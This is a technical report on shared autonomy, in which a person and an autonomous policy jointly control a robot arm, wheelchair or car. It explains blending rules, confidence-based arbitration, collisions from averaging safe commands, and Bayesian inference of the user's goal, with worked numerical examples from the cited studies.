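# Shared autonomy: how a person and an AI control one system together

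## Background: one system, two controllers

In shared autonomy, a person and an autonomous policy, a program that can choose actions by itself, jointly control one system while it runs. The system can be a robot arm, a car, a drone or a cursor on a screen. For example, a person with a motor impairment might use a joystick to steer a robot arm and fetch a cup. Jain and Argall built a system for such tasks, which Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) include in their overview *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*. Its arm can move in six independent ways, called degrees of freedom, but a joystick usually controls only two or three at a time. Some motions are also harder to control than others. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021) note in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that turning the hand reduces operators' performance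 considerably more than moving it from place to place.

Jain and Argall's software does part of this work. It uses the user's inputs to estimate which object they want, computes its own motion toward that object, and mixes this motion into the user's command in a proportion that depends on its confidence in the estimate. The user keeps steering throughout and can push the other way if the estimate is wrong.

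Researchers often call the person in such a system the pilot and the software the copilot. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), a paper on one such copilot, gives three reasons not to automate the whole task. First, in most real settings a machine cannot easily deduce the user's goal. Second, full automation reduces the user's autonomy, which may lower performance and engagement. The third reason is more of a value judgment, that technology should assist people rather than replace them. Selvaggio and colleagues add that safety rules and ethical concerns sometimes require a human operator, as in surgery.

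### Basic vocabulary

Much of the research borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. At each time step the system is in a state s. For the arm, the state might be the joint angles and the positions of the objects on the table. An action a is the command for that step, such as a velocity for the hand. The system then moves to a new state s′, possibly with some randomness. A policy π is a rule, often a neural network, that maps the state to an action or to probabilities over actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s.

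The reward r is a number that scores each step, say 1 when the hand grasps the cup and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. The action value Q(s, a) is the sum of discounted rewards that one can expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

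Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ],

where E stands for the average over everything random and a′ is the policy's action in the next state. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of what comes next. Many learning methods estimate Q from experience and then favour the actions with the highest values.

A system with two controllers has three distinct actions at every step: the person's action aₕ, the machine's action aₘ, and the action a that the system executes. Arbitration is the rule that determines a from aₕ and aₘ. Only the executed action moves the arm, so only it determines the next state. This matters a great deal when one of the controllers is still learning.

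The standard model of reinforcement learning does not represent arbitration separately. A modeller can treat it as part of the environment's randomness, so that some of the machine's proposals appear to have unexpected effects. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, grant that this loses no expressive power, but they object that it conflates how a person judges a proposal with how the world responds to the executed action. In their model, one controller proposes an action and the other evaluates it in a context that includes who holds authority and how much attention is available. Only then is the proposal resolved into an executed action. A distracted person may not notice a suggestion that an attentive one would accept or reject, in which case a fallback behaviour takes over.

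### Neighbouring arrangements

Under manual control, the system always executes the person's action, a = aₕ, and under full autonomy it always executes the machine's, a = aₘ. Teleoperation is manual control from a distance. In supervisory control, the person gives a goal, such as "pick up the cup", and a lower-level routine works out the motions. In traded control, the person and the machine take turns having full control. In shared control, in the narrow sense, both act on the same motions at the same time.

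Traded and shared control are hard to separate in practice, because turns can be very short. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) defines shared control more broadly. Under its definition, a person and an AI must control one system through a common interface, directly and in real time. This includes systems that pick one of the two commands at each moment, but excludes software that only advises. A map application that suggests a destination from the driver's calendar does not share control of the car, because it never operates the steering, the accelerator or the brakes. The broader definition suits the subject better, because much of the work on training relies on a person who takes control for a few seconds and then hands it back.

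Authors disagree about the names. Selvaggio and colleagues reserve "shared control" for systems in which a human sets the division of labour, and "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust it automatically, based on what they infer about the person or the surroundings. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Shared Control/Autonomy*, use the terms interchangeably, arguing that the ideas and the practice overlap too much for the distinction to hold. This report also uses them interchangeably, but usually says "shared autonomy". The formulas are more confusing, because the weight α is the machine's share in Farhadi and colleagues and the human's share in Selvaggio and colleagues. In this report, α always means the machine's share.

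### From tongs behind a wall to learned policies

Remote handling of radioactive material gave engineers an early reason to put a machine between a person's hand and the work. Raymond Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois filed a patent for a master-slave manipulator in 1949. An Argonne report, *Master-Slave Manipulator*, describes tongs behind a shielding barrier that move exactly as a handle on the safe side moves. Control was purely manual, so the mechanism would have transmitted the operator's mistakes as faithfully as their skill.

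Exact correspondence fails when the signal takes seconds to arrive. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed supervisory control for such cases, in which the operator issues higher-level commands and a local routine carries them out. According to a history by Hagenow and colleagues, which Sheridan reviewed, the term "shared control" appeared in the early 1970s during work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and took suitable control actions. These systems closely resembled the joystick arm, which came some forty years later. "Shared autonomy" entered robotics in the early 1990s with ROTEX, a German space robot experiment in which the robot handled local, sensor-guided work such as turning a shaft.

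At about the same time, Louis Rosenberg introduced the virtual fixture. *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance* (1992) compares it to a ruler, which helps a person draw a straighter line faster and with less attention, and stops the pencil from slipping where it should not go. A virtual fixture gives similar help through computed forces and sounds. The operator of a remote robot feels a wall or a groove that does not exist at the worksite, and because the computer generates it on the operator's side, communication delays do not affect it. Rosenberg had eight people wear an upper-body exoskeleton and steer a robot arm to put pegs into holes, with and without various fixtures. The fixtures raised performance by as much as 70 percent. Although the group was small and the task standardized, the result showed that assistance could be useful without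 any model of what the operator was trying to do. Rosenberg also noted that if a fixture needs complex computation or detailed knowledge of the workspace, it might be better to automate the task.

Later systems tried to work out what the operator wanted. Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 policy blending method inferred the most plausible target from the hand's path so far and combined the user's command with motion toward it. Over the last decade, researchers have increasingly used machine learning to provide the assistance. Reddy and colleagues demonstrated a learned copilot for drones in 2018, and from 2020 Losey and colleagues used neural networks to translate simple joystick input into movements of a robot arm's many joints. The newest work builds on large generative policies, including vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Hagenow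 and colleagues still call the autonomy of such models brittle and see this as a reason to keep a person involved.

For their survey, they searched two large robotics venues and the journal *Science Robotics* for the years 2020 to 2024, found 405 papers and kept 195. The largest groups are assistive robots (49 papers), general manipulation (46) and medical robots (35). Surgery's true share is probably larger, because the search did not cover its specialist conferences. In 111 papers, the main benefit to the person is that the machine refines a coarse or imperfect command. Classical methods are still the most common, with optimization in 41 papers and input blending in 32. Reinforcement learning appears in 20, though 8 of those date from 2024, and large language models appear in 3.

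Evidence from human subjects is limited, despite the number of papers. Of the 195 papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, which typically means no user study or an informal demonstration by the authors. The remaining studies had a median of ten participants, and most experiments lasted under an hour. Results are also hard to compare because the tasks and measures differ so much between papers.

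### Two directions of help

In the joystick example the machine helps the person, but the person can also help the machine. Cimolino and Graham contrast two vehicles. A smart power wheelchair monitors the commands of a user who has trouble with the joystick, and changes them when there is a risk of collision. A car with a highway driving system does most of the driving, and the driver has to watch it and take over when necessary. They classify 55 systems from six fields, including games and surgery, by who supervises whom. The AI supervises the person in 23 systems, including all nine mobility aids, and the person supervises the AI in 9. Supervision is mutual in 6 systems, and there is none in the other 17.

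The second direction also helps prevent damage while the machine is still learning. A learning agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and on a real car or robot some of those actions do damage. A human supervisor can take over, replacing the agent's actions with their own for a stretch of steps, or veto an action without demonstrating a better one. During training, the system then executes a mixture of human and agent actions, known as the behaviour policy, which can differ a good deal from the agent's own policy. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), for instance, trains a driving policy from takeovers.

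Success means something different in each direction. A copilot succeeds if the person does better with it than alone and is content to work that way. A learning agent succeeds if it eventually drives well with little or no help, so the supervisor's workload should shrink during training. A copilot can misread the user and push toward the wrong cup, while a learning agent's safety during training depends on its supervisor staying alert.

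### Four ways to combine two actions

Suppose the user pushes the joystick straight ahead to move the arm forward at 10 cm per second. The cup is a little to the left, so the software would move the arm forward at 8 cm per second and left at 4 cm per second.

Weighted blending takes an average of the two commands:

a = (1 − α) aₕ + α aₘ.

With α = 0.5, the hand moves 9 cm per second forward and 2 cm per second to the left. With α = 0 the user has full control, and with α = 1 the machine does. The weight can be fixed, or it can change from moment to moment with the machine's confidence about the goal or the distance to an obstacle. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* points out that in much of the earlier work, designers had to tune the trade-off by experiment. The weight can also differ between motions. For example, the user can have full control of the hand's position while the machine has full control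 of its orientation, which Hagenow and colleagues call divisible control.

Switching executes either the user's command or the machine's, so α is always 0 or 1. The hand goes either straight ahead, as the user asked, or left, as the machine chose. The designer must decide when to switch and who makes that decision. In a takeover, the supervisor triggers the switch; other systems hand over control when the machine's confidence drops. Cimolino and Graham's table lists 13 systems that select one command and 42 that combine the two, including all eight surgical systems.

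A third method feeds the person's command to the machine as an input, and the machine alone produces the final action. The policy π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, aₕ). Given the scene on the table and a push straight ahead, a policy trained on many successful grasps might output a smooth curve to the cup. Conditioning the policy this way can make very crude input usable, but it doesn't guarantee the person any fixed share of the outcome. How closely the arm follows the person's command depends on how the designers trained and set up the policy.

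Filtering changes the person's command only when it is unsafe. If A(s) is the set of safe actions in state s, the filter executes the member of A(s) closest to aₕ. When nothing is in the way, the hand moves straight ahead at 10 cm per second and misses the cup, because the filter corrects only unsafe commands. When a vase is in the way, the hand slows or veers just enough to avoid it. A filter needs a description of danger but no estimate of the person's goal, so its task is narrower than a copilot's. Cimolino and Graham give the example of a wheelchair whose user steers into traffic. The software they describe infers that the user meant to turn right and follow the sidewalk, so it switches to its own command and does that. A filter would make the smallest correction that keeps the chair out of the road, and the user might stop at the curb.

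## Blending the person's command with the machine's

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave weighted blending the form that many later papers use. Let Q be the robot's current configuration, for example its joint angles. The user's input asks for a next configuration U, while the software predicts that the user really wants the configuration P. The robot then moves to

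Q′ = (1 − α) U + α P.

This is a point on the straight line from U to P, and α sets how far along the line it lies. The rule works equally well for velocities. If u = U − Q is the movement the user asks for and p = P − Q is the movement the software proposes, subtracting Q from both sides gives

Q′ − Q = (1 − α) u + α p,

which is the average from the joystick example, with u in place of aₕ and p in place of aₘ.

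Blending helps because it shrinks the user's errors. Suppose the prediction is correct and the user's input misses it by an error e, so that U = P + e. The rule then gives Q′ = P + (1 − α) e. With α = 0.5, half of the error reaches the robot, so the user can be twice as imprecise and still grasp the cup. If the prediction is wrong, the user has to counteract the machine's share of the command as well as deal with the difficulties of the interface.

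### Older methods as special cases

Several older forms of assistance fit the rule with a suitable choice of P and α. For a virtual fixture that guides the hand along a path, P is the point on the path nearest to the user's input. If the user's input is 2 cm off the path and α is 0.5, the hand is only 1 cm off. A larger α makes the fixture stiffer, and at α = 1 the hand cannot leave the path. The user can still move freely along it, because U and P differ only in the direction perpendicular to the path.

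A potential field is an imaginary force that pushes the robot away from obstacles. A simple controller multiplies this push, r, by a constant k and adds it to the user's command, u, giving u + kr. Dividing by 1 + k turns the sum into a blend of u and r in which r has weight α = k/(1 + k), so adding and blending move the robot in the same direction and differ only in speed. The designer fixes the trade-off between obeying the user and avoiding obstacles once, by choosing k.

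In automatic takeover, α jumps from 0 to 1 when some condition is met. For example, in a system that Kofman and colleagues built in 2005, the user steers the robot's arm toward an object, and the robot completes the grasp by itself once its hand is close enough.

The rule excludes very little, since any motion the machine could choose fits it with α = 1. It is useful because it separates two design decisions, how to predict P and how to set α, so researchers can study one while holding the other fixed.

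### Timid and aggressive help

Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on how much confidence the software has in its prediction. Their simplest measure of confidence uses only distance:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D).

Here d is the distance to the predicted goal, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. The idea is that a goal becomes more plausible as the hand gets closer to it. A designer could instead use the probability the software assigns to the goal.

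A rule that converts confidence into α can be timid, keeping help small even when confidence is high, or aggressive, taking control early. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) uses one rule of each kind. The aggressive rule sets α to 1 as soon as confidence c reaches 0.4. The timid rule raises α steadily from 0 at c = 0.4 to 0.6 at c = 0.8 and caps it there.

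In the joystick example with the cup and D = 50 cm, the user commands the hand to move straight ahead at 10 cm per second, while the software would move it forward at 8 cm per second and left at 4.

| Distance to cup | Confidence c | Timid α | Timid motion (cm/s) | Aggressive α | Aggressive motion (cm/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 cm | 0.3 | 0 | 10 forward | 0 | 10 forward |
| 30 cm | 0.4 | 0 | 10 forward | 1 | 8 forward, 4 left |
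| 20 cm | 0.6 | 0.3 | 9.4 forward, 1.2 left | 1 | 8 forward, 4 left |
| 10 cm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 8.8 forward, 2.4 left | 1 | 8 forward, 4 left |

If the user does want the cup, aggressive help gets the hand there sooner. Now suppose they want a glass on the right, and push forward at 8 cm per second and right at 4 while the software still heads for the cup. At 20 cm from the cup, timid help moves the hand right at 1.6 cm per second, which is slow but in the correct direction. Aggressive help moves it left at 4, whatever the user does with the joystick. At 10 cm from the cup, even timid help lets the hand move left at 0.8, and the user has to push right at more than 6 to reverse it.

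The example also shows a weakness of using distance to measure confidence. Confidence rises as the hand approaches the predicted object, even when the machine is moving the hand there, so the machine can become more confident in a wrong prediction by acting on it.

The aggressive rule also makes the motion change abruptly at 30 cm. According to *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), such jumps can disorient users, and more recent work tends to vary the weight smoothly. The paper lists rules that consider contact force, speed, nearby obstacles, the user's expertise and mutual trust. The rule can also be learned. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement* (2021) describes a trained controller that outperformed direct control on reaching and grasping, although the experiments used simulated users.

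### A guarantee against getting stuck

When the person's command and the machine's conflict, they can cancel out and leave the robot motionless. Dragan and Srinivasa call this state an inescapable local minimum if the robot stays put whatever the user does next. They prove that it can occur only when the machine behaves like an adversary.

The robot stands still when (1 − α) u + α p = 0. For the state to be inescapable, this has to hold for every input u that the user might try. If α were 0 for some nonzero input, the robot would simply carry out that input and move. So α must be positive for every nonzero u, and the equation can be rearranged to

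p = −k u, with k = (1 − α)/α, or equivalently α = 1/(k + 1).

The machine would have to oppose each possible input directly, with exactly the weight that cancels it. When k = 0, the machine proposes no movement (p = 0) and has full control (α = 1). An ordinary copilot can also stop the hand, for example by pushing backward at 10 cm per second while the user pushes forward at 10 cm per second, with α = 0.5. But its proposal does not change to oppose each new input, so the user can move again by pushing left.

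The theorem guarantees only that some input will move the robot, possibly in the wrong direction or into an obstacle. A machine with α = 1 that drives toward the wrong cup satisfies it, even though the user has no influence on the motion at that moment.

### The 2012 experiment

Earlier studies had conflicting results on how much help people want. You and Hauser found that users preferred a fully autonomous mode on a complex motion-planning problem in simulation, while Kim and colleagues found that users preferred manual control when grasping objects. Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that task difficulty and prediction accuracy explained the difference, and they designed an experiment to vary both.

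Eight students, four men and four women, controlled a robot arm with their bodies. A camera system tracked their posture and converted it into an arm configuration U. Two objects stood on a table, and the participant always had to grasp the farther one, which was within comfortable reach in the easy tasks and at the limit of the interface's reach in the hard ones. In the "right" condition, the experimenters told the robot which object the participant wanted. In the "wrong" condition, the software predicted that the participant wanted the object closest to their input, so it chose the wrong one until the participant's arm came nearer to the correct one.

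Each participant tried timid and aggressive help on all four combinations, for 64 trials in total. In this within-subjects design, each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill between people matter less. Participants first practised without assistance, and the experimenters balanced the order of tasks and modes.

A trial took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and trials with a wrong prediction took 30.1 seconds longer than trials with a right one. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower than timid help overall, but this average hides large differences between conditions:

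- When the prediction was wrong, timid help was faster on both easy and hard tasks.
- On easy tasks with a right prediction, the two modes took about the same time.
- On hard tasks with a right prediction, aggressive help was faster for every participant.

Dragan and Srinivasa had also expected a three-way interaction among difficulty, correctness and aggressiveness, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.11, against their threshold of 0.05).

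The overall advantage of timid help depends on how often the robot is wrong, which the experimenters had set at half of the trials. They estimate from their data that aggressive help is more efficient overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16 percent of cases. If that figure is a simple break-even point, a mistaken takeover loses about five times as much time as a correct one saves, since 0.84/0.16 is roughly 5.

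Preferences mostly followed the timings, with a correlation of 0.66. But when the robot's prediction was right on hard tasks, a few participants strongly preferred aggressive help despite a small time difference, because they valued its precision. When its prediction was right on easy tasks, opinions were split, and some people chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control. A few participants did not notice that the aggressive mode had taken over, because the robot did what they intended and they believed they were steering it.

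These findings help reconcile the earlier studies, because You and Hauser's task was hard and Kim and colleagues' tasks were easier. The 16 percent figure is less reliable, because it comes from eight students and one kind of error, which participants could correct by moving their arm toward the other object. This correction would probably be harder with a joystick, because the requested configuration is never far from the robot's current one. The journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the individual user.

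### Two safe commands can average into a collision

The rule includes no check that the blended motion is safe. Trautman (2015) points out in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that the average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe.

Suppose a powered wheelchair moves forward at 50 cm per second toward a pillar 2 m ahead. To clear the pillar, the chair has to be at least 60 cm to one side when it gets there, 4 seconds from now. The person steers left at 20 cm per second and would pass 80 cm to the left. The machine steers right at 20 cm per second and would pass 80 cm to the right. Both commands are safe. With α = 0.5, the sideways motion is

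0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0,

and the chair drives straight into the pillar.

Changing α doesn't help much. The chair ends up 160α − 80 cm to the right of centre, so it clears the pillar only if α is at most 0.125 or at least 0.875. The safe weights therefore give nearly all the steering to one party, and if that party is the machine, it overrides a person who was steering well. Timid help is the safer choice when the software picks the wrong cup, but it is the more dangerous one here because most of its weights lead to a crash.

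Blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one because the safe commands form two separate groups, one on each side of the pillar. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside the set. If the set of safe commands is convex, a blend of two of them is always safe, but an obstacle in the way usually makes the set nonconvex. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives this explanation and notes that linear blending is still among the most widely used methods.

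A guard that ignores unsafe human commands would never intervene in the pillar example, because the person's command is safe and only the average is unsafe. The guard would have to check the blended command instead. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) uses two driving scenarios to describe a further difficulty. In one, an inattentive driver looks up, panics and jerks the wheel toward oncoming traffic, and a guard rightly ignores the input. In the other, the car has to merge into heavy traffic. The driver sees a gap, perhaps after eye contact with another driver, but the software finds no route that it rates as safe enough, so the same guard blocks the driver and the car stays where it is.

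Trautman also objects on statistical grounds that goal-directed blending counts the person's inputs twice. The software uses the inputs to infer a goal and plans toward it, and the rule then averages that plan with the same inputs. There is no principled way to adjust α to compensate. The double counting makes the weights hard to justify as probabilities, but it does not by itself show that the assistance is poor.

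### An automated search for failures

Fontaine and Nikolaidis looked for such collisions in simulation. They compared blending with hindsight optimization, in which the machine alone chooses the motion and uses the person's input only as evidence about the goal. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) describes this as the difference between combining the two parties in parallel and in series.

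In each scenario, a robot arm had to get past an obstacle to reach one object. A simulated user steered along the shortest collision-free path, with random sideways errors at five points. With only one possible goal, confidence was always 1, so the timid rule kept α at its maximum of 0.6. Aggressive help would have given the machine full control, making blending identical to hindsight optimization.

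For each method, the search program generated 20,000 scenarios. It started with random ones, then repeatedly made a small change to a stored scenario and ran the result. It sorted the scenarios into a grid by the sideways distance between the two objects, the size of the user's errors and whether the arm hit the obstacle. In each cell it kept the scenario that took longest. This procedure, called MAP-Elites, produces a varied collection of difficult cases, whereas ordinary optimization would produce a single worst case.

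Coverage is the share of grid cells for which the search found at least one scenario, not the rate at which a method fails. It was 69 percent for blending and 47 percent for hindsight optimization. The difference arises because half of the grid is reserved for collisions, so a method that never collides can fill at most 50 percent of the cells. Hindsight optimization left the collision half almost empty, and its few collisions came from delays in the simulator. Blending filled much of that half, including cells in which the user steered almost perfectly. In those cases the person and the machine had chosen opposite sides of the obstacle, as Trautman had predicted.

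Blending was also slower in the scenarios without a collision, averaging 7.95 seconds against 6.70, partly because opposing commands cancelled out and slowed the arm. Both averages come from the slowest scenario in each cell, so they describe difficult cases rather than ordinary use.

Hindsight optimization can also fail. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found an unexpected case when they replayed scenarios from a separate search. Two bottles stood one behind the other, and the simulated user steered almost perfectly toward the far one. The arm stopped at the near bottle and stayed there because the software had assigned too high a probability to that bottle being the target. A real user could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, but would have had to work against the robot's assistance. Yousefi and colleagues also note that serial methods like this one need more computation,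 and that users report less comfort with them even where they perform better.

The collision problem persists in systems that use much more capable policies. *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's commands with those of a pretrained vision-language-action model. Its listed limitations include collisions when the model goes left around an obstacle and the user wants to go right. *BlenDAgger* (2026) applies the same formula, with the same meaning of α, to human corrections of a robot policy during training.

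### Choosing a path jointly

Trautman's own solution is to stop averaging and choose among complete trajectories. The software considers many possible paths h for the person and f for the machine, and gives each pair a score:

score(h, f) = ψ(h, f) × p(h | the person's inputs) × p(f | the surroundings).

The second factor is the probability that the person intends path h. The third factor is high for paths that are safe and efficient given the obstacles and the people nearby, whose movements the full model also predicts. The factor ψ measures how closely the person's path h agrees with the machine's path f. Trautman uses ψ = exp(−(h − f)²/2γ), which falls as the two paths diverge, and the constant γ sets how much divergence the system tolerates. The machine follows path f from the highest-scoring pair.

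Blending turns out to be a special case. Suppose that the person's path is known to be u and that the machine's paths follow a single bell curve with centre p and variance v. The best f then maximises exp(−(u − f)²/2γ) × exp(−(f − p)²/2v). Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

f = (v u + γ p)/(v + γ),

which is the blending rule with α = γ/(γ + v). The derivation shows what the rule takes for granted, namely that each party has only one reasonable way forward.

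At the pillar, the machine has two likely paths. Suppose it gives the right-hand path a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand path 0.4, and the person is clearly heading 80 cm to the left. With √γ = 80 cm, the agreement factor is 1 for the left-hand path and exp(−2), or about 0.14, for the right-hand path, which is 160 cm away. Multiplying each probability by its agreement factor gives scores of 0.4 for left and about 0.08 for right, so the chair goes left, as the person wants. The software never selects a path through the pillar because no such path has a meaningful probability.

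Trautman argues that this approach replaces hand-tuned weights with data, but someone still has to choose γ. With √γ = 200 cm, the right-hand path scores about 0.44, which is more than 0.4, so the chair overrides the person. The chair still passes the pillar safely, which is the approach's main advantage over blending.

The 2016 paper calls the method generalized shared control and applies it to the merging car. The software keeps a low-probability path into the traffic among its options, and the driver's input raises that path's score enough for the car to take it. Trautman says the method is optimal, but that holds only relative to the joint probability model, which nobody knows in advance and designers have to approximate. The 2015 paper reports no experiments, and the driving scenarios are thought experiments. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a probabilistic framework for navigation, starts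 from the same problem that a planner offering only one trajectory toward the most likely goal can conflict with the user.

### Separate weights and no weights

A simpler approach is to give each direction of motion its own α. If the person has full control of the wheelchair's sideways motion and the machine has full control of its forward speed, the two steering commands can no longer cancel. *Trading Transparency for Stability* (2026) applies a refined version of this idea to a remote-controlled robot that opens the doors of unanchored furniture. The software reduces the operator's force only in the direction that exceeds a limit, and only as much as necessary. If the operator pulls with 20 newtons and the limit is 15, α is (20 − 15)/20 = 0.25 in that direction, so the robot pulls with 15 newtons. The operator's force in other directions goes through unchanged.

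Even with separate weights, combining parts of two safe plans can produce an unsafe one. Suppose the machine plans to pass the pillar on the right, moving forward at 80 cm per second and sideways at 30, which is safe. If the chair combines this forward speed with the person's 20 cm per second to the left, it reaches the pillar after 2.5 seconds, having moved only 50 cm sideways, 10 cm less than it needs to clear the pillar.

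*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (Maeda, 2022) combines the two commands without an explicit weight. It guides the robot with a movement primitive, a motion rule that acts like a damped spring attached to the goal, with an extra term that shapes the path. If something pushes the robot aside, the primitive continues toward the goal from the new position. Maeda treats the user's input as such a push. In the "continuous" version, the robot follows the sum of the primitive's motion and the user's. In the "alternated" version, the primitive pauses while the user steers and resumes when the user stops.

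To show the problem with a fixed α, Maeda simulated a robot that repeated a demonstrated path after an obstacle had moved, while a virtual operator pushed the robot away from the obstacle. The best weight, meaning the highest α that still avoided a collision, was 0.1 for one obstacle position and 0.6 for another, so a weight tuned for the second position would have caused a collision in the first. Both versions of the primitive avoided the obstacle in both positions.

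Eleven people then used the method to steer a simulated mobile robot. When the object they had to reach changed without warning, they spent over 60 percent less time giving input than with plain teleoperation, and they took no longer to reach it. They rated the alternated version less tiring than teleoperation and about as easy to use, but their opinions of the continuous version varied widely.

Both versions still have some form of the weight. In the alternated version, α is effectively 0 while the user steers and 1 otherwise, so the method is a form of switching with a smooth return to the goal. In the continuous version, the stiffness of the spring determines how strongly the machine pulls. The primitives in this study also don't avoid obstacles by themselves. In a second task with moving obstacles, teleoperation led to slightly fewer collisions than the primitives. When Maeda ran that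 task without user input, in more than half of the trials the robot spent at least a fifth of its time in collision.

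## Inferring the person's goal and helping before it is certain

The blending rule takes the software's prediction P as given. Most systems produce P by first estimating the person's goal and then computing a motion toward it. They estimate the goal from the person's steering because asking for it has drawbacks. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out that many choices lie on a continuum, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite to cut. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people and robots collaborate less effectively when the person has to state each goal.

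### From steering to probabilities

The calculation starts with a prior P(g), the probability of each goal g before the user has moved. It also needs a model of how people steer. The usual model describes a noisily rational user, who tends to take efficient paths but makes errors. If C_g(ξ) is the cost of a path ξ to someone who wants goal g, for example its length, the model gives the path the probability

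P(ξ | g) ∝ exp(−β C_g(ξ)).

Each extra unit of cost makes a path less likely by the same factor. The constant β describes how consistently the user steers: a large β means that they nearly always take the best path, and β = 0 makes all paths equally likely. Many systems set β to 1. Bayes' rule then combines the model with the prior to give the posterior, the probability of each goal given what the user has done:

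P(g | ξ) = P(ξ | g) P(g) / Σ P(ξ | g′) P(g′),

where the sum covers all goals g′ on the list.

Partway through a task, the software has seen only part of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa handle this by assuming the cheapest continuation. For simple cost functions and β = 1, their formula reduces to

P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) exp(−detour to g).

The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of getting from the current position to g, minus the lowest cost of getting from the start to g. A goal becomes improbable if reaching it would mean the user has already made a large detour.

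Suppose a cup stands 30 cm straight ahead of the robot's hand, and a glass stands 40 cm to the right of the cup, 50 cm from the hand. The user moves the hand 20 cm directly toward the glass, leaving it 30 cm from the glass and 24 cm from the cup. If the user wants the glass, they have made no detour. If they want the cup, the detour is 20 + 24 − 30 = 14 cm. If a goal's likelihood falls by a factor of e for every 10 cm of detour, the cup's factor is exp(−1.4), or about 0.25, so with equal priors the glass has a probability of 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the user reaches for the cup four times out of five, the cup's prior is 0.8 and the two goals are about equally likely.

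### The current position and the whole path

A simpler predictor uses only the current input and picks the nearest object. Dragan and Srinivasa call this amnesic prediction. In the example, it picks the cup, even though the user has moved straight toward the glass.

Dragan and Srinivasa compared the amnesic method with the detour formula on the paths that the eight participants had steered in their 2012 experiment. They checked each method's prediction at every point along a path, and the detour formula identified the correct object for significantly more of the path. The comparison was unfair to the amnesic method because the target was always the farther of two objects. They estimate that a balanced set of targets would have raised the amnesic method's success rate by almost 50 percentage points, but found that the detour formula would still have been more accurate. Both methods would do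 worse with more objects. Prediction was easier under timid assistance, because participants steered less precisely when the robot took over aggressively.

Dragan and Srinivasa looked for weaknesses by keeping the recorded paths and moving the other object to new positions. The detour formula failed when the two objects lay in line with the starting point. If the user moves exactly along the line, the detour is zero for both objects until the hand reaches the nearer one, so the formula cannot separate them. A small sideways error counts more heavily against the nearer object. Suppose the objects are 30 and 60 cm straight ahead, and the hand is 28 cm forward and 3 cm to the side. The detour is about 1.8 cm for the near object and 0.3 cm for the far one, so the formula favours the far one even though the hand has almost reached the near one. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest using a prior that gives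 closer goals more weight here.

In some scenes the formula also wrongly favoured the rightmost object, because people do not steer along the shortest path. Some participants moved one joint at a time, for example. This failure is harder to fix because a better cost function would have to come from data on how people operate the robot.

The detour formula also counts motion the machine produced, so, like distance-based confidence, it can reinforce a wrong prediction. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) avoids this feedback by scoring only the user's inputs. For each goal, the method calculates how probable each joystick command was, given where the hand was at the time, and multiplies these probabilities together.

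### Waiting for confidence

Even a good predictor may need a long time to become confident. Systems that predict a single goal and then assist with it, which Javdani and colleagues call predict-then-act, provide little or no help until they are confident. When people used a robot arm to spear food with a fork in one experiment, such a system took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold and assisted for an average of only 31 percent of the time.

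The delay was a particular problem because the hardest part came first. The joystick controlled two of the arm's six degrees of freedom at a time, and users pressed a button to switch between pairs. Before approaching any piece of food, they had to turn the fork to point downward, which took several switches. Every piece required this rotation, so the software could infer little from it about which one the user wanted. By the time the software could tell, the user had done most of the tedious work, even though the software could have turned the fork without knowing the goal.

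### Choosing an action with the goal unknown

Javdani and colleagues formalize this idea as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing actions when part of the state is hidden. Here the user's goal is hidden, while the positions of the arm and the objects are known. The software keeps a belief, which is a probability p(g) for each goal, and updates it with every joystick input. The best action minimizes the expected total cost, which accounts for any information the software might receive later.

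Computing that action exactly is generally infeasible when positions and movements are continuous. Hindsight optimization, also known as QMDP, simplifies the problem by assuming that the goal will become known immediately after the next action. Let Q_g(a) be the cost-to-go of action a for goal g, meaning the cost of a itself plus the cheapest way to reach g afterwards. Here Q measures cost rather than reward, so lower is better. The machine picks the action that minimises

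Σ p(g) Q_g(a).

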